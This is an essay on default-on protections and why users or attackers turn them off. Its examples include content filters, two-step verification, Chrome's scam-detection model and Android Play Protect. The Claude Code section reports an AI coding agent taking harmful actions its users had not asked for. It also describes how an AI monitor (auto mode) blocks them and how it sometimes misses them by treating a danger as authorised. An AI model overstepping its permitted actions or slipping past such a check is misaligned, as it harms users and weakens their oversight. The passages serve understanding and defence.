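Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which puts studies with different outcomes on one scale. For a yes-or-no choice, a standard conversion turns 0.68 into odds about 3.4 times as high. If 30% of people would turn on a protection themselves, about 60% would keep it on as a default, and if only 5% would turn it on, about 15% would keep it on.

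The effect of defaults varied a lot between studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as implied advice or were attached to what they already had.

Sky's result is far above this average, which would have raised a filter's uptake from 5% to only about 15%. Part of the gap comes from how Sky's roll-out group was selected. Another likely reason is that participants in many default experiments see a form with one option already selected. That is more like the set-up screen than a filter that comes on while the customer is doing something else.

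Researchers seriously disagree about how far to trust such averages. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and clearer labels are others. The paper reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43, but also signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that found an effect are more likely to be published than studies that found none. A reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022), reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for this bias and estimated the average effect at 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14.

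That correction is a good reason to distrust claims about nudges in general, but it is weaker evidence against defaults. The 0.04 is an average over very different techniques, so one of them could still have a strong effect. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the corrected result was inconclusive. The 0.68 is still probably too high, because it also rests largely on published studies.

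Evidence that defaults matter also comes from outside the journals. Sky's roll-out covered millions of homes, and Ofcom published figures for all four providers, including the low ones. It is hard to see what besides the default could have put Sky so far ahead of its three competitors within months. In my reading, these studies still support the view that defaults can have very large effects when people don't have to face the choice, but no single number predicts the effect for a new product.

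Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American workplace retirement savings plans that enrolled employees automatically. Over the long run, automatic enrolment raised savings by only 0.6% of income, because people changed jobs and many withdrew their money when they left. A default can therefore have a large effect on who is enrolled but a much smaller effect on how much they save.

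### Keeping a protection and using it

Instagram's nudity blurring, which is on by default for teenagers, shows the same gap. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reports that 99% of people, including teenagers, had kept it on since its global launch. In June 2025, over 40% of the blurred images people received stayed blurred. The feature also warns people who are about to forward a suspected nude image, and in May 2025 they decided not to forward it about 45% of the time.

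The 99% is a share of people, but the 40% is a share of images and the 45% is a share of attempts to forward one. Suppose 1,000 people have the feature, 990 keep it on, and 100 of those 990 each receive one blurred image. At Meta's rates, about 40 of the 100 leave the image blurred and up to 60 open it. The other 890 also kept the protection on, but it has never blurred an image for them, and they have had no reason to turn it off.

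Opening an image doesn't necessarily mean the blur has failed. An adult may want to see a picture from a partner, and can do so with one tap. It is more worrying when a 14-year-old opens a picture from a stranger, but Meta's figures don't separate the two cases. Meta also didn't report how many people change their minds about forwarding an image when they get no warning, so the warning may account for only part of the 45%.

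The 99% doesn't show how much the default decided either, because Meta gave no figure for similar people who had to turn the feature on themselves. It also doesn't measure free choice for everyone, since teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to turn the blurring off.

The same problem affects Meta's other retention rates. Meta reports that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 stayed in the restrictions of their Teen Accounts, which they also need permission to loosen. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) puts the figure for its newer content setting at nine in ten. Alice, a safety company that Meta hired to test the settings, confirmed that teenagers can't choose the looser option without a parent. Teenagers who never asked, whose parents refused or who like the setting all count as having stayed. Separately, Fairplay tested whether the filters behind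 these settings catch what they should, and the results were discouraging.

### Did a default reduce harm?

In 2021 Google began to enrol users automatically in two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a tap on the user's phone, as well as the password. This is not protective AI, but it is a rare case of a company turning on a security feature for a huge number of people and reporting its effect on the harm they suffered.

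In January 2018, when two-step verification was opt-in, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, according to The Washington Times (2018). By February 2022, Google had turned it on for more than 150 million people and required it for another 2 million YouTube creators. Kim (2022) reported 50% fewer compromised accounts among those users in *Making you safer with 2SV*.

Kim, who directs account security at Google, said in Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change* that the 50% is the improvement in the same users after they adopted the feature. Google didn't compare them with a similar group that it had left alone, so anything else that changed over the period, such as a drop in attacks or better spam filtering, could have contributed. Kim also suggested that the 50% may understate the benefit to later groups, because the first users may have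 been more careful than average and so had less to gain.

Google didn't say how many users kept the feature on, but the 50% drop in compromises allows a rough inference. This assumes that the figure covers everyone Google enrolled, that the feature caused the whole drop, and that anyone who turned it off faced the same risk as before. At least half of users must then have kept it, because even perfect protection for fewer than half could not have halved the total. On the same assumptions, if 80% kept it, the feature prevented 62.5% of the compromises they would otherwise have had.

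Microsoft has given a much higher figure for this kind of protection, saying that it can block over 99.9% of account compromise attacks. But this is a share of attacks rather than accounts, and one account may face thousands of automated attempts to guess its password. A protection that stops nearly all of them can still leave the account open to an attacker who tricks its owner into approving a login.

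For a scam detector, the equivalent of Google's figure would be how much money users lose before and after the company turns it on for them, ideally compared with a randomly chosen group that gets it later. Retention can't replace that measurement, because a useless detector that never bothers anyone could have a retention rate of nearly 100%.

### Does high retention mean that people consent?

Sky presented its retention rate as a sign that customers had taken "a much more active interest" in the filter. The breakdown fits that description poorly, since only 1% of the customers in the roll-out had the stricter setting and 61% had the one Sky chose for them. Choose pointed out that many of them may have looked at the setting and found it suitable, but many others may never have looked at it.

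Sky also mentioned that only 27 people called for help during the six-month roll-out. The company took this as proof that the process was easy. It may have been, but people who don't know they have a filter will also rarely call about it.

Some people who keep a default protection know about it and want it. Others know about it and would rather be without it, but never get round to changing the setting. The rest don't know it is there. In Britain, Ofcom found in 2016 that only 58% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 had heard of internet providers' filters, according to figures Baroness Benjamin gave, even though Sky had already switched its filter on for millions of homes.

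The Open Rights Group objected that turning on a filter in a home without children does not give the customer an informed choice. Sky replied that customers did get a choice, on the page that appeared when they first tried to open a blocked site. That page is the best argument for counting retention as consent, because someone who sees it, understands it and leaves the filter on has made a decision. Sky never published how many people saw the page or how many of those kept the filter. The retention rate among people who saw the page would be far more useful than the 70% figure, which also includes customers who never reached it.

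Based on the published figures, the share of Sky's customers who actually approved of the filter could be almost anywhere between the 8% of new customers who accepted it when asked and the 62% who kept the parental controls. The 8% isn't a firm minimum, because the two groups differed and people in a hurry may refuse things they would have liked.

Turning a protection on or off takes an action, so it reveals more about what a person wants than leaving the setting alone does. The 30% who removed Sky's filter almost certainly objected to something about it, if only to one blocked page. Likewise, a billion people who opt in to a protection are better evidence of approval than a billion who have not opted out. To learn whether its users consent to a default, a company could ask a random sample of them whether they know the protection is on and whether they would choose it themselves.

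## Who turns protection off, and why?

The most detailed recent data on people who remove a protection comes from software developers who use Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A coding agent is an AI program that does programming work on its own, editing files and running commands on the developer's computer, where one bad command could delete a week's work or publish a password. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and the developer approved or rejected each request. Although these permission prompts aren't protective AI, because the developer has to spot harmful requests, developers could switch them off much as phone users can switch off a scam detector, and Anthropic recorded how often they did.

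### Developers and permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous command and approved the rest would approve 99.9%. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they do read some of what they are shown. However, a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while few people have preferences about a command that lists files. The gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence about how carefully people check for danger.

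Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that bypasses the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow more than they seem to. Approving every command that starts Python, a programming language, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

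A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Because this figure counts sessions rather than people, a few heavy users could account for much of it. For example, if 90 developers each start one session a day with prompts on, and ten others each start three a day with prompts off, then 10% of the developers account for the 25% of sessions that bypass the prompts.

Experienced users remove more of the checks. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study from February 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust building gradually. It adds that the default required manual approval, so part of the rise may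 come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the rate among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may now supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions mostly steer the work, and they come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

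Some of the bypassed sessions may be quite safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which isolates commands from the rest of the computer, as a safe way to avoid the prompts, though it takes work to set up and maintain. A developer can also bypass the prompts inside a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic's 25% figure doesn't separate these sessions from those on an ordinary laptop that holds passwords, so the share run with no protection could be considerably lower.

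### An experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

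The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own environment. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures are enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
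|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection as a second check on auto mode. They stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but testers who click through everything would also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, so some of the decline may be due to careless testers making up more of the group by then.

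The study doesn't measure how well developers protect their own work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Being evaluated could have made them more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. So 13.6% probably underestimates how vigilant an engineer would be with a company's customer database. The low stakes are less likely to account for all of auto mode's lead, because a real developer would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match it on these commands.

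Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

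A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the experiment, so the false alarm rate also matters. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

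### The new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got one prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Large companies and customers who reach Claude through other cloud services had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those three plans.

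The change removed most of the interruptions but left developers in control. They can switch to another mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can set a default for a whole organisation or disable auto mode. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code returns to manual prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so after a false alarm the agent usually tries again without the developer having to do anything.

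Auto mode also suspends the very broad rules that many users had written, such as one that approves anything run by Python. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, have no approval button, so a developer who wants to take one of these actions must change mode or run the command by hand.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it reports that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. But Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because the old default's constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards a worse option, bypassing the checks entirely.

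### Why people stop reading warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A person who has approved 50 harmless commands may look at the next one without taking it in. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling with further repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance each time held attention better.

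People don't ignore all warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity, but only 18% of phishing warnings and 23% of malware warnings. Certificate warnings usually came from harmless configuration mistakes, whereas phishing warnings were usually correct. The warnings also differed in design, so reliability can't explain the whole difference, but people evidently respond to some warnings that they see rarely and have reason to believe.

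Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when threats are rare, as the earlier calculation for scam messages showed. Each false alarm wastes a few seconds and, through habituation, makes the user a little less likely to read the next warning, which might be real. Permission prompts are an extreme case because they don't detect anything. They appear for safe and dangerous commands alike, so the developer can't tell from the prompt whether a command is safe.

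### Is it rational to ignore security advice?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who reject security advice are often making a sensible choice, because everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Herley's best-known comparison weighs the time users would spend checking web addresses for signs of phishing against the money phishing takes from them. He valued an hour of an American internet user's time at $14.50, twice the minimum wage, and counted 180 million users, so an hour of everyone's time was worth about $2.6 billion. Checking for one minute a day adds up to about six hours a year per user, or roughly $16 billion in total. Direct losses to phishing were about $60 million a year. Even if the checking had prevented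 all phishing, it would have cost more than 250 times as much as it saved. The average loss was 33 cents per user per year, which at $14.50 an hour justifies 83 seconds of effort a year.

The same method works for a scam detector. At Herley's wage, the invented user in the earlier example, whose detector saved an expected $6.90 a year, should put up with up to about 29 minutes of false alarms a year. The user who stood to save $600 should accept up to about 41 hours. Even with the same phone and the same alerts, the first user could be right to turn the detector off when doing so would be an expensive mistake for the second.

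Permission prompts look worse by this calculation. If a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends five seconds on each of 100 prompts a day, 230 days a year, the prompts cost about $1,900 a year. If the developer stops 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, the prompts pay for themselves only if all the dangerous commands together would otherwise do at least $14,000 or so of damage a year. They could easily do that much in a bank's payment system, but almost certainly not in a hobby project.

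One objection to Herley is that skipping a precaution can be rational for the person who does it but bad for people collectively, because that person doesn't always bear the loss. Criminals use hijacked computers to attack other people, and a careless approval can expose an employer's customers. Fagan and Khan (2016) surveyed 290 people for *Why Do They Do What They Do?* and found that participants' reasons for following or ignoring security advice were mostly about themselves and seldom about others.

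Another objection is that people may not make the calculation at all. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, using a simulated bank account that held participants' real study payments. They told participants the risk of a break-in and how much a second login step would reduce it. Somewhat more than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and people facing higher risks were more likely to do so. The result partly supports Herley, but the setting was unusually favourable because participants knew the exact risks, while phone owners don't know their odds of meeting a scammer in the next year.

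Habituation is also a problem for Herley's view, since someone who no longer notices a warning isn't weighing the effort of heeding it. A defender could reply that learning to ignore a nearly worthless signal is a reasonable policy, even if each click is thoughtless. That holds as long as the risk stays the same, but a habit formed on hundreds of harmless commands carries over when a developer connects the agent to a live database.

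Herley's argument is strongest against precautions that demand constant attention from everyone. It gives much less reason to remove a check that runs in the background and rarely interrupts, because the main drawback he weighed was the time precautions take from users.

### The dispute over Chrome's local model

The argument over Chrome's local AI model showed that drawbacks other than lost time also lead people to remove a protection. In January 2026 Google added a switch to Canary, the experimental version of Chrome. ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* reported that turning the switch off removed Gemini Nano, the model behind Chrome's scam detection, from the computer. Collins, in *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*, called the switch a rare win for users but said the benefit of the AI version over the older scam detection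 wasn't clear. Users deciding whether to keep the model couldn't easily judge that benefit either. Google began offering the switch in the ordinary version of Chrome in February.

Many people learned about the model only in May, from That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. The computer scientist Alexander Hanff, who wrote it, had created a fresh Chrome profile for an automated test, and no human typed or clicked in it. Within a day, Chrome began downloading the 4 GB file without asking permission, and the installation took under 15 minutes. Hanff argued that Chrome should have shown a box with buttons to allow or skip the download, or waited until the user first tried an AI feature. He also objected that Chrome downloads the file again after it is deleted. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed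 this on a Mac, where the file came back within minutes.

Google replied on 6 May that Chrome had offered the model since 2024, that it powers "important security capabilities like scam detection", and that users had been able to remove it in the settings since February. Engadget pointed out that Hanff seemed to have missed this switch. But the switch arrived about two years after the model, and Google's reply didn't answer Hanff's main complaint, which was that Google had never asked users for permission.

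The dispute then moved to a promise beside the switch in Chrome 147 that the models run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Google removed those words in Chrome 148, which heise online's article *Chrome* confirmed by comparing the two versions. In a follow-up post, That Privacy Guy offered three explanations: the promise had been false, the design was about to change, or Google's lawyers didn't want to defend the wording. Heise online suggested that Google might be preparing to let websites use the model.

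The first explanation has some support, because Bawa and colleagues had publicly described a year earlier how Chrome passed the model's signals to Google under Enhanced Protection. The old wording was therefore misleading for people with that setting, and removing it made the text more accurate. But the change also took away a reassurance in a week when many cautious users were looking for one, and the new text didn't explain what Chrome does send.

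In October, Hanff (2026) reported that around 30 of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface for advertising or fingerprinting (recognising a browser by its technical peculiarities). This is one critic's own count, but if it is right, some people have a good privacy reason, unrelated to scam detection, to remove the model.

### One switch for several features

Chrome's scam check uses the same model as its writing, summarising and tab features, so the switch Google offered controls all of them, along with websites' access to the model. A Google spokesperson told WIRED, in *How to Disable Google's Gemini in Chrome*, that with the switch off, "certain security features will not be available". Someone who objects only to the AI writing tools, or only to websites using the model, cannot use the switch to block that one use and keep the scam check.

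Suppose a user values the scam check at $7 a year and would pay $10 a year to be rid of everything else the model does. If one switch controls everything, turning it off leaves the user $3 better off. With two switches, the user would keep the scam check, turn off the rest, and be $10 better off. Google can therefore learn very little about what this user thinks of scam protection from the decision to turn everything off, and would be wrong to count it as a rejection.

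The text beside the switch mentions scam detection, but much of the advice that people followed in May gave it little prominence. *Google Chrome’s silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026), from Malwarebytes, a security company that sells its own protection software, lists scam detection among the model's uses. Its instructions for turning off the AI features, added six days later, don't warn readers that they will lose scam detection.

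How much protection these people gave up depends on whether they had opted in to Enhanced Protection, which was required for the model's immediate warnings. Those with strict privacy objections had probably never opted in, so they lost almost nothing by deleting the model. Those who had opted in but disliked the download or the other AI features lost a real layer of protection. The dispute is good evidence of why people remove a protection, but not of how often, because Google hasn't published how many people turned the model off.

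### Which reasons would a better product remove?

| Reason for turning protection off | What would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A background check that rarely asks the user anything | A few decisions that only the user can make |
| False alarms | Fewer errors, or errors that cost the user nothing | Some errors, because threats are rare |
| Privacy | Local processing, a request before installation and separate switches | Objections to any software that reads pages or listens to calls |
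| Storage | A smaller model, or a check on the company's servers | Small disks, or more data sent to the company |
| Distrust | Outside audits and a record of accurate statements | People who want nothing from that company |
| Legitimate expert work | Exceptions limited to one task or an isolated environment | Work that requires the dangerous thing itself |

Better engineering can remove most of the first two reasons, and auto mode shows one way to do it. Privacy and storage are harder because fixing one can worsen the other. In *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, Kerns (2026) found that Chrome took up about 1.5 GB on one Mac with its AI features off, so the 4 GB model is far larger than the rest of the browser. Moving the scam check to Google's servers, as Google did in October for people with Enhanced Protection, saves space but sends Google more of what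 people read. Separate switches for the scam check and the writing tools wouldn't free the space, because both need the same model.

The model can also stay off a computer after Chrome automatically removes it from a nearly full disk, because Chrome doesn't download it again until something requests it, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Counts of computers without the model will therefore include some whose users never chose to remove it.

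Making a detector more accurate doesn't address users' distrust of the company behind it. In his answer to Google, That Privacy Guy told the head of Chrome, "You do not have my trust", and added that he wouldn't use any AI model Google made. The realistic alternative for someone with this view is a tool from another company. A company that asked before installing its product and made precise privacy promises would probably lose fewer undecided users.

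Experts can have good reason to overrule a detector even when it is right. A researcher who studies malicious software has to keep samples that an antivirus program correctly identifies as dangerous, and someone investigating a phishing site has to open it. Improving the detector makes it more likely to block them. They need a way past the protection, but a narrow one is often enough, such as an exception for one folder or a separate machine, which leaves the protection running for their own e-mail and bank account.

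## How do attackers exploit the off switch?

Attackers get past a switchable protection in three ways. They persuade the owner to turn it off (a coached switch-off), gain control of the device and turn it off themselves, or find a device on which it is already off. A scammer may find it easier to fool the owner into turning off a scanner than to get a malicious app past it.

### From a failed payment to a coached switch-off

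Malay Mail (2025) described a scam that Singapore's police had warned about. Victims gave their contact details to what looked like a seller of services. Scammers then wrote to them on WhatsApp and asked them to pay a S$5 membership fee or a deposit through a link. When the payment failed, the scammers told them to install an Android app, supposedly to fix the problem. The app let the scammers control victims' phones remotely and steal one-time passwords from their text messages. In some cases, the scammers also guided victims through turning off Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner.

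With Play Protect off, victims got no alert when they installed malicious software, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory on Malware Scams Involving Phishing Links Sent Through WhatsApp* (2025). The police told phone owners to keep Play Protect on and "not heed the scammer's advice to disable it". When victims hesitate, scammers may phone them to add pressure, according to the force's *Advisory on the Prevalence of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* (2024). Scammers often stay on the line and give step-by-step instructions so that victims have no chance to pause or ask for help, according to Help Net Security's *Google slows Android sideloading to trip up scammers*.

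A correct warning may not stop the scam. In an invented call based on these accounts, a woman is trying to install the app when Play Protect warns her that it is harmful. The caller says this is a false alarm, that phones always flag apps from outside Google's store, and that she should turn the scanner off until the payment goes through. This sounds reasonable to her because she has seen false alarms before, and if the caller predicted the warning, its appearance makes him look competent. She turns the scanner off and installs the app, which gives the caller control of her phone.

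Such callers also want users to do things other than turn off the scanner. *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) lists actions that Google has tried to block or warn about during calls, including installing an app from outside the store for the first time, giving an app the accessibility permissions that let it control the phone, and sharing the screen while a banking app is open.

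The Singapore figures don't show how often scammers persuade victims to disable Play Protect. Stomp's *Android users, beware of malware scams* reports that one wave of scams had caused losses of more than S$2.4 million since February. It says scammers "often" tell victims to disable Play Protect, while Malay Mail says this happens "in some cases". Neither gives the number of victims who disabled it.

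### What the older technical-support scams show

Scammers were persuading people to bypass security warnings long before phones had scam detectors. *Dial One for Scam* (Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis, 2016) studied web pages that showed fake virus warnings and a number to call for help. The researchers called 60 of these numbers, posed as people who knew little about computers, and gave the scammers remote access to disposable virtual machines.

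The scammers presented normal features of Windows as signs of infection. In 67% of the calls they pointed to stopped background services, which any Windows computer has. They spent an average of 17 minutes on the call before naming a price, which averaged $290.90. During that time they guided the caller in installing remote-access software and clicking through the security dialogues.

Makers of remote-access software warned users not to let strangers connect. Some scammers worked prominent warnings into their story to put the caller at ease. Others supplied an older version of the software without the warning. The researchers followed every instruction, so the study shows what scammers try but not how often real victims comply.

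Scammers can be this patient and still make money. Suppose one caller in four pays the average price. Four calls of 17 minutes then bring in $290.90, or about $257 per hour of talking. If a new warning adds five minutes of persuasion to every call, the scammer still makes about $198 an hour. A warning that slows the scammer down will therefore reduce each call centre's income, but it won't make the business unprofitable unless it also makes more victims hang up.

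Coaching also makes the usual measures of how many people have protection misleading. Suppose a scammer gets a victim to turn Play Protect off for ten minutes while installing the scammer's app, and it stays on for the rest of the year. The scanner was off when the victim needed it, but the phone had protection for 99.998% of the year, and a survey on almost any day would count it as protected.

### When the attacker turns it off

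Attackers who control a device may be able to switch off its protection without the owner's help. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory on Malware-Enabled Scams on Android Devices Targeting Senior Citizens* (2026) describes at least eight cases since 1 April, with losses of at least S$69,000. Victims answered advertisements for activities for older people and installed an app that supposedly listed them. Some later found that ScamShield, an app that blocks scam calls and texts, had disappeared from their phones. A scammer posing as a government or police official then contacted them. The police don't say how ScamShield was removed, but its absence could have made it easier for the scammer to reach them.

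Attackers have also found ways past banks' own checks. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory on the Prevalence of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* (2025) describes scams in which victims turned off Play Protect and sometimes also installed a networking app. The scammers could then get around the bank's anti-malware measures and log in with stolen details.

The best figures on disabled security tools come from companies that investigate attacks on organisations. One is Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. Its *2024 Year in Review* (2025) covers ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand payment. Attackers removed security tools in 48% of Talos's ransomware cases, tried and failed in 4%, and didn't try in 31%. Talos couldn't determine what happened in the other 17%.

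The 48% is a share of all cases, so it understates how often an attempt works. Where Talos knew the outcome, attackers succeeded in 48 out of every 52 attempts, or 92%. With the undetermined cases included, the success rate could be anywhere from 70%, if they were all failed attempts, to 94%, if they were all successful.

Talos doesn't give the number of cases behind these percentages. If there were 50, the 4% would represent two cases, and the 95% confidence interval around the 48% would run from about 34% to 62%.

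Attackers often removed the tools soon after logging in. According to Cisco Talos, they took advantage of products that didn't require a password to uninstall or that the organisation had configured badly. Attackers uninstalled protection in most of the cases Talos handled that involved RansomHub, one of the most active ransomware groups that year. The organisations involved had over 18,000 employees on average, so even large organisations with security staff can lose their protection this way.

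Some attackers get into company computers by coaching an employee. In a campaign that began in November 2024, they flooded an employee's mailbox with spam, then called a few days later, posing as IT support, and offered to fix it. The employee gave them remote access, and they installed ransomware.

More recent sources suggest the practice has spread, but they give no updated rate. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again*, published in April 2026, says ransomware operators are "increasingly" disabling security tools, but the success rate it cites is from 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026) covers an analysis by Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. Halcyon found that shutting down security tools before encrypting files had become standard among leading groups.

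### Why incident data give no rate for ordinary users

Investigators mostly see attacks that got far enough for someone to call them in. Suppose attackers try to disable protection at 100 companies and succeed at 40. At 55 of the other 60, the protection stops the attack and nobody calls investigators. The investigators see 40 successes and five failures, a success rate of 89%, when the true rate is 40%.

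The organisations are also very different from individual phone owners. An intruder in a company network may find an administrator's password and use it to remove protection from thousands of machines, while a scammer usually has to manipulate one phone owner at a time. The Talos figures are good evidence that capable attackers try to remove protection early and that they often succeed, but they don't show what share of phone owners will lose protection this way.

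### Protection that is already off

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 selected cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Investigators found unprotected systems in about 194 of them (29.35%). A case counts even if only one machine among thousands was unprotected, so the figure doesn't measure the share of computers without protection. It may also include organisations that never installed protection on every machine, so it doesn't show how often someone turned protection off.

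Attackers can also benefit when protection is running but set to alert an administrator without blocking anything. Cisco Talos found many successful ransomware attacks in which the security product was in this "audit-only" mode. In some, the product raised alerts at every stage, from the first break-in to the ransomware itself, and nobody acted on them.

Intruders sometimes avoid protected machines, so they have no reason to disable the protection on them. SANS, a security training organisation, describes cases documented by the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers touched only one monitored computer during a three-hour attack and did the rest of their work from unmonitored systems.

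None of these sources gives the share of phones or home computers on which Play Protect or antivirus software is off, or how often those devices become infected. Without knowing how common unprotected devices are, we can learn little about risk from the share of victims who had no protection. For example, 29% of the organisations in Sophos's cases had an unprotected system. If only 5% of all comparable organisations had one, those organisations would be about eight times as likely as the others to appear in Sophos's cases, but if 29% had one, there would be no difference in risk. Microsoft's old comparison of infection rates doesn't settle the question for home users, because other differences between the groups it compared could have affected their infection rates.

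### What does "the user turned it off" prove?

A record that the user turned protection off doesn't show that the user chose freely, because attackers want it off too. The settings may record the same event whether the user turned off a scanner out of dislike for its false alarms, turned it off because a caller lied that it was blocking a refund, or never touched it because a malicious app with control of the screen pressed the button.

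Such a record is more suspicious when it belongs to a fraud victim. Suppose that, out of a million phone owners, 20,000 turn off Play Protect because they want to and scammers talk another 100 into it. Only about one switch-off in 200 is coached, so a company that studies all of them can reasonably conclude that most were voluntary. But if 20 of the 20,000 and all 100 of the coached owners later lose money to a malicious app, five in six of these victims were coached. A bank that assumes one of these victims made a free choice will usually be wrong.

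The circumstances in which an owner turned off the scanner are better evidence of an attack than the fact that it is off. An owner who turned it off while sharing their screen on a call from an unknown number, then installed an app from outside the store a minute later, was probably following the caller's instructions. An owner who turned it off when no call was in progress and left it off for a year probably made the choice independently.

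Even a detailed record is useful only if it survives. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports insufficient logging in 42% of cases that quarter, up from 18% in the previous one. One reason was that organisations had kept logs only on the device, where attackers deleted them. An older Sophos study, covered in Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases*, found logs missing in nearly 42% of cases, and criminals had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those. Logs can also be missing without an attacker's involvement. In Sophos's 2026 report, the most common cause was that the logs were unavailable, and many firewalls kept them for only seven days.

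### Would attackers simply find another way?

If attackers can always switch to another method, protecting the off switch may only change how people lose their money. Some scammers do adapt. In 2024 the Singapore Police Force reported that scammers might suggest that victims with iPhones, which couldn't run the malicious Android app, borrow an Android phone. In 2025 scammers persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over, because the authorities find gold harder to track. There were at least 131 such cases, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026).

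Singapore is a good place to look for displacement, in which attackers switch to another route when one is blocked. Google announced in October 2024 that it would stop users there from turning off Play Protect during calls, because scammers had often tricked people into doing so (Techgoondu, *Google enhances Android anti-scam protections starting in Singapore*, 2024). The block had reached the rest of the world by May 2025 (Android Authority, *These new Android tools could stop scammers from robbing your loved ones*, 2025).

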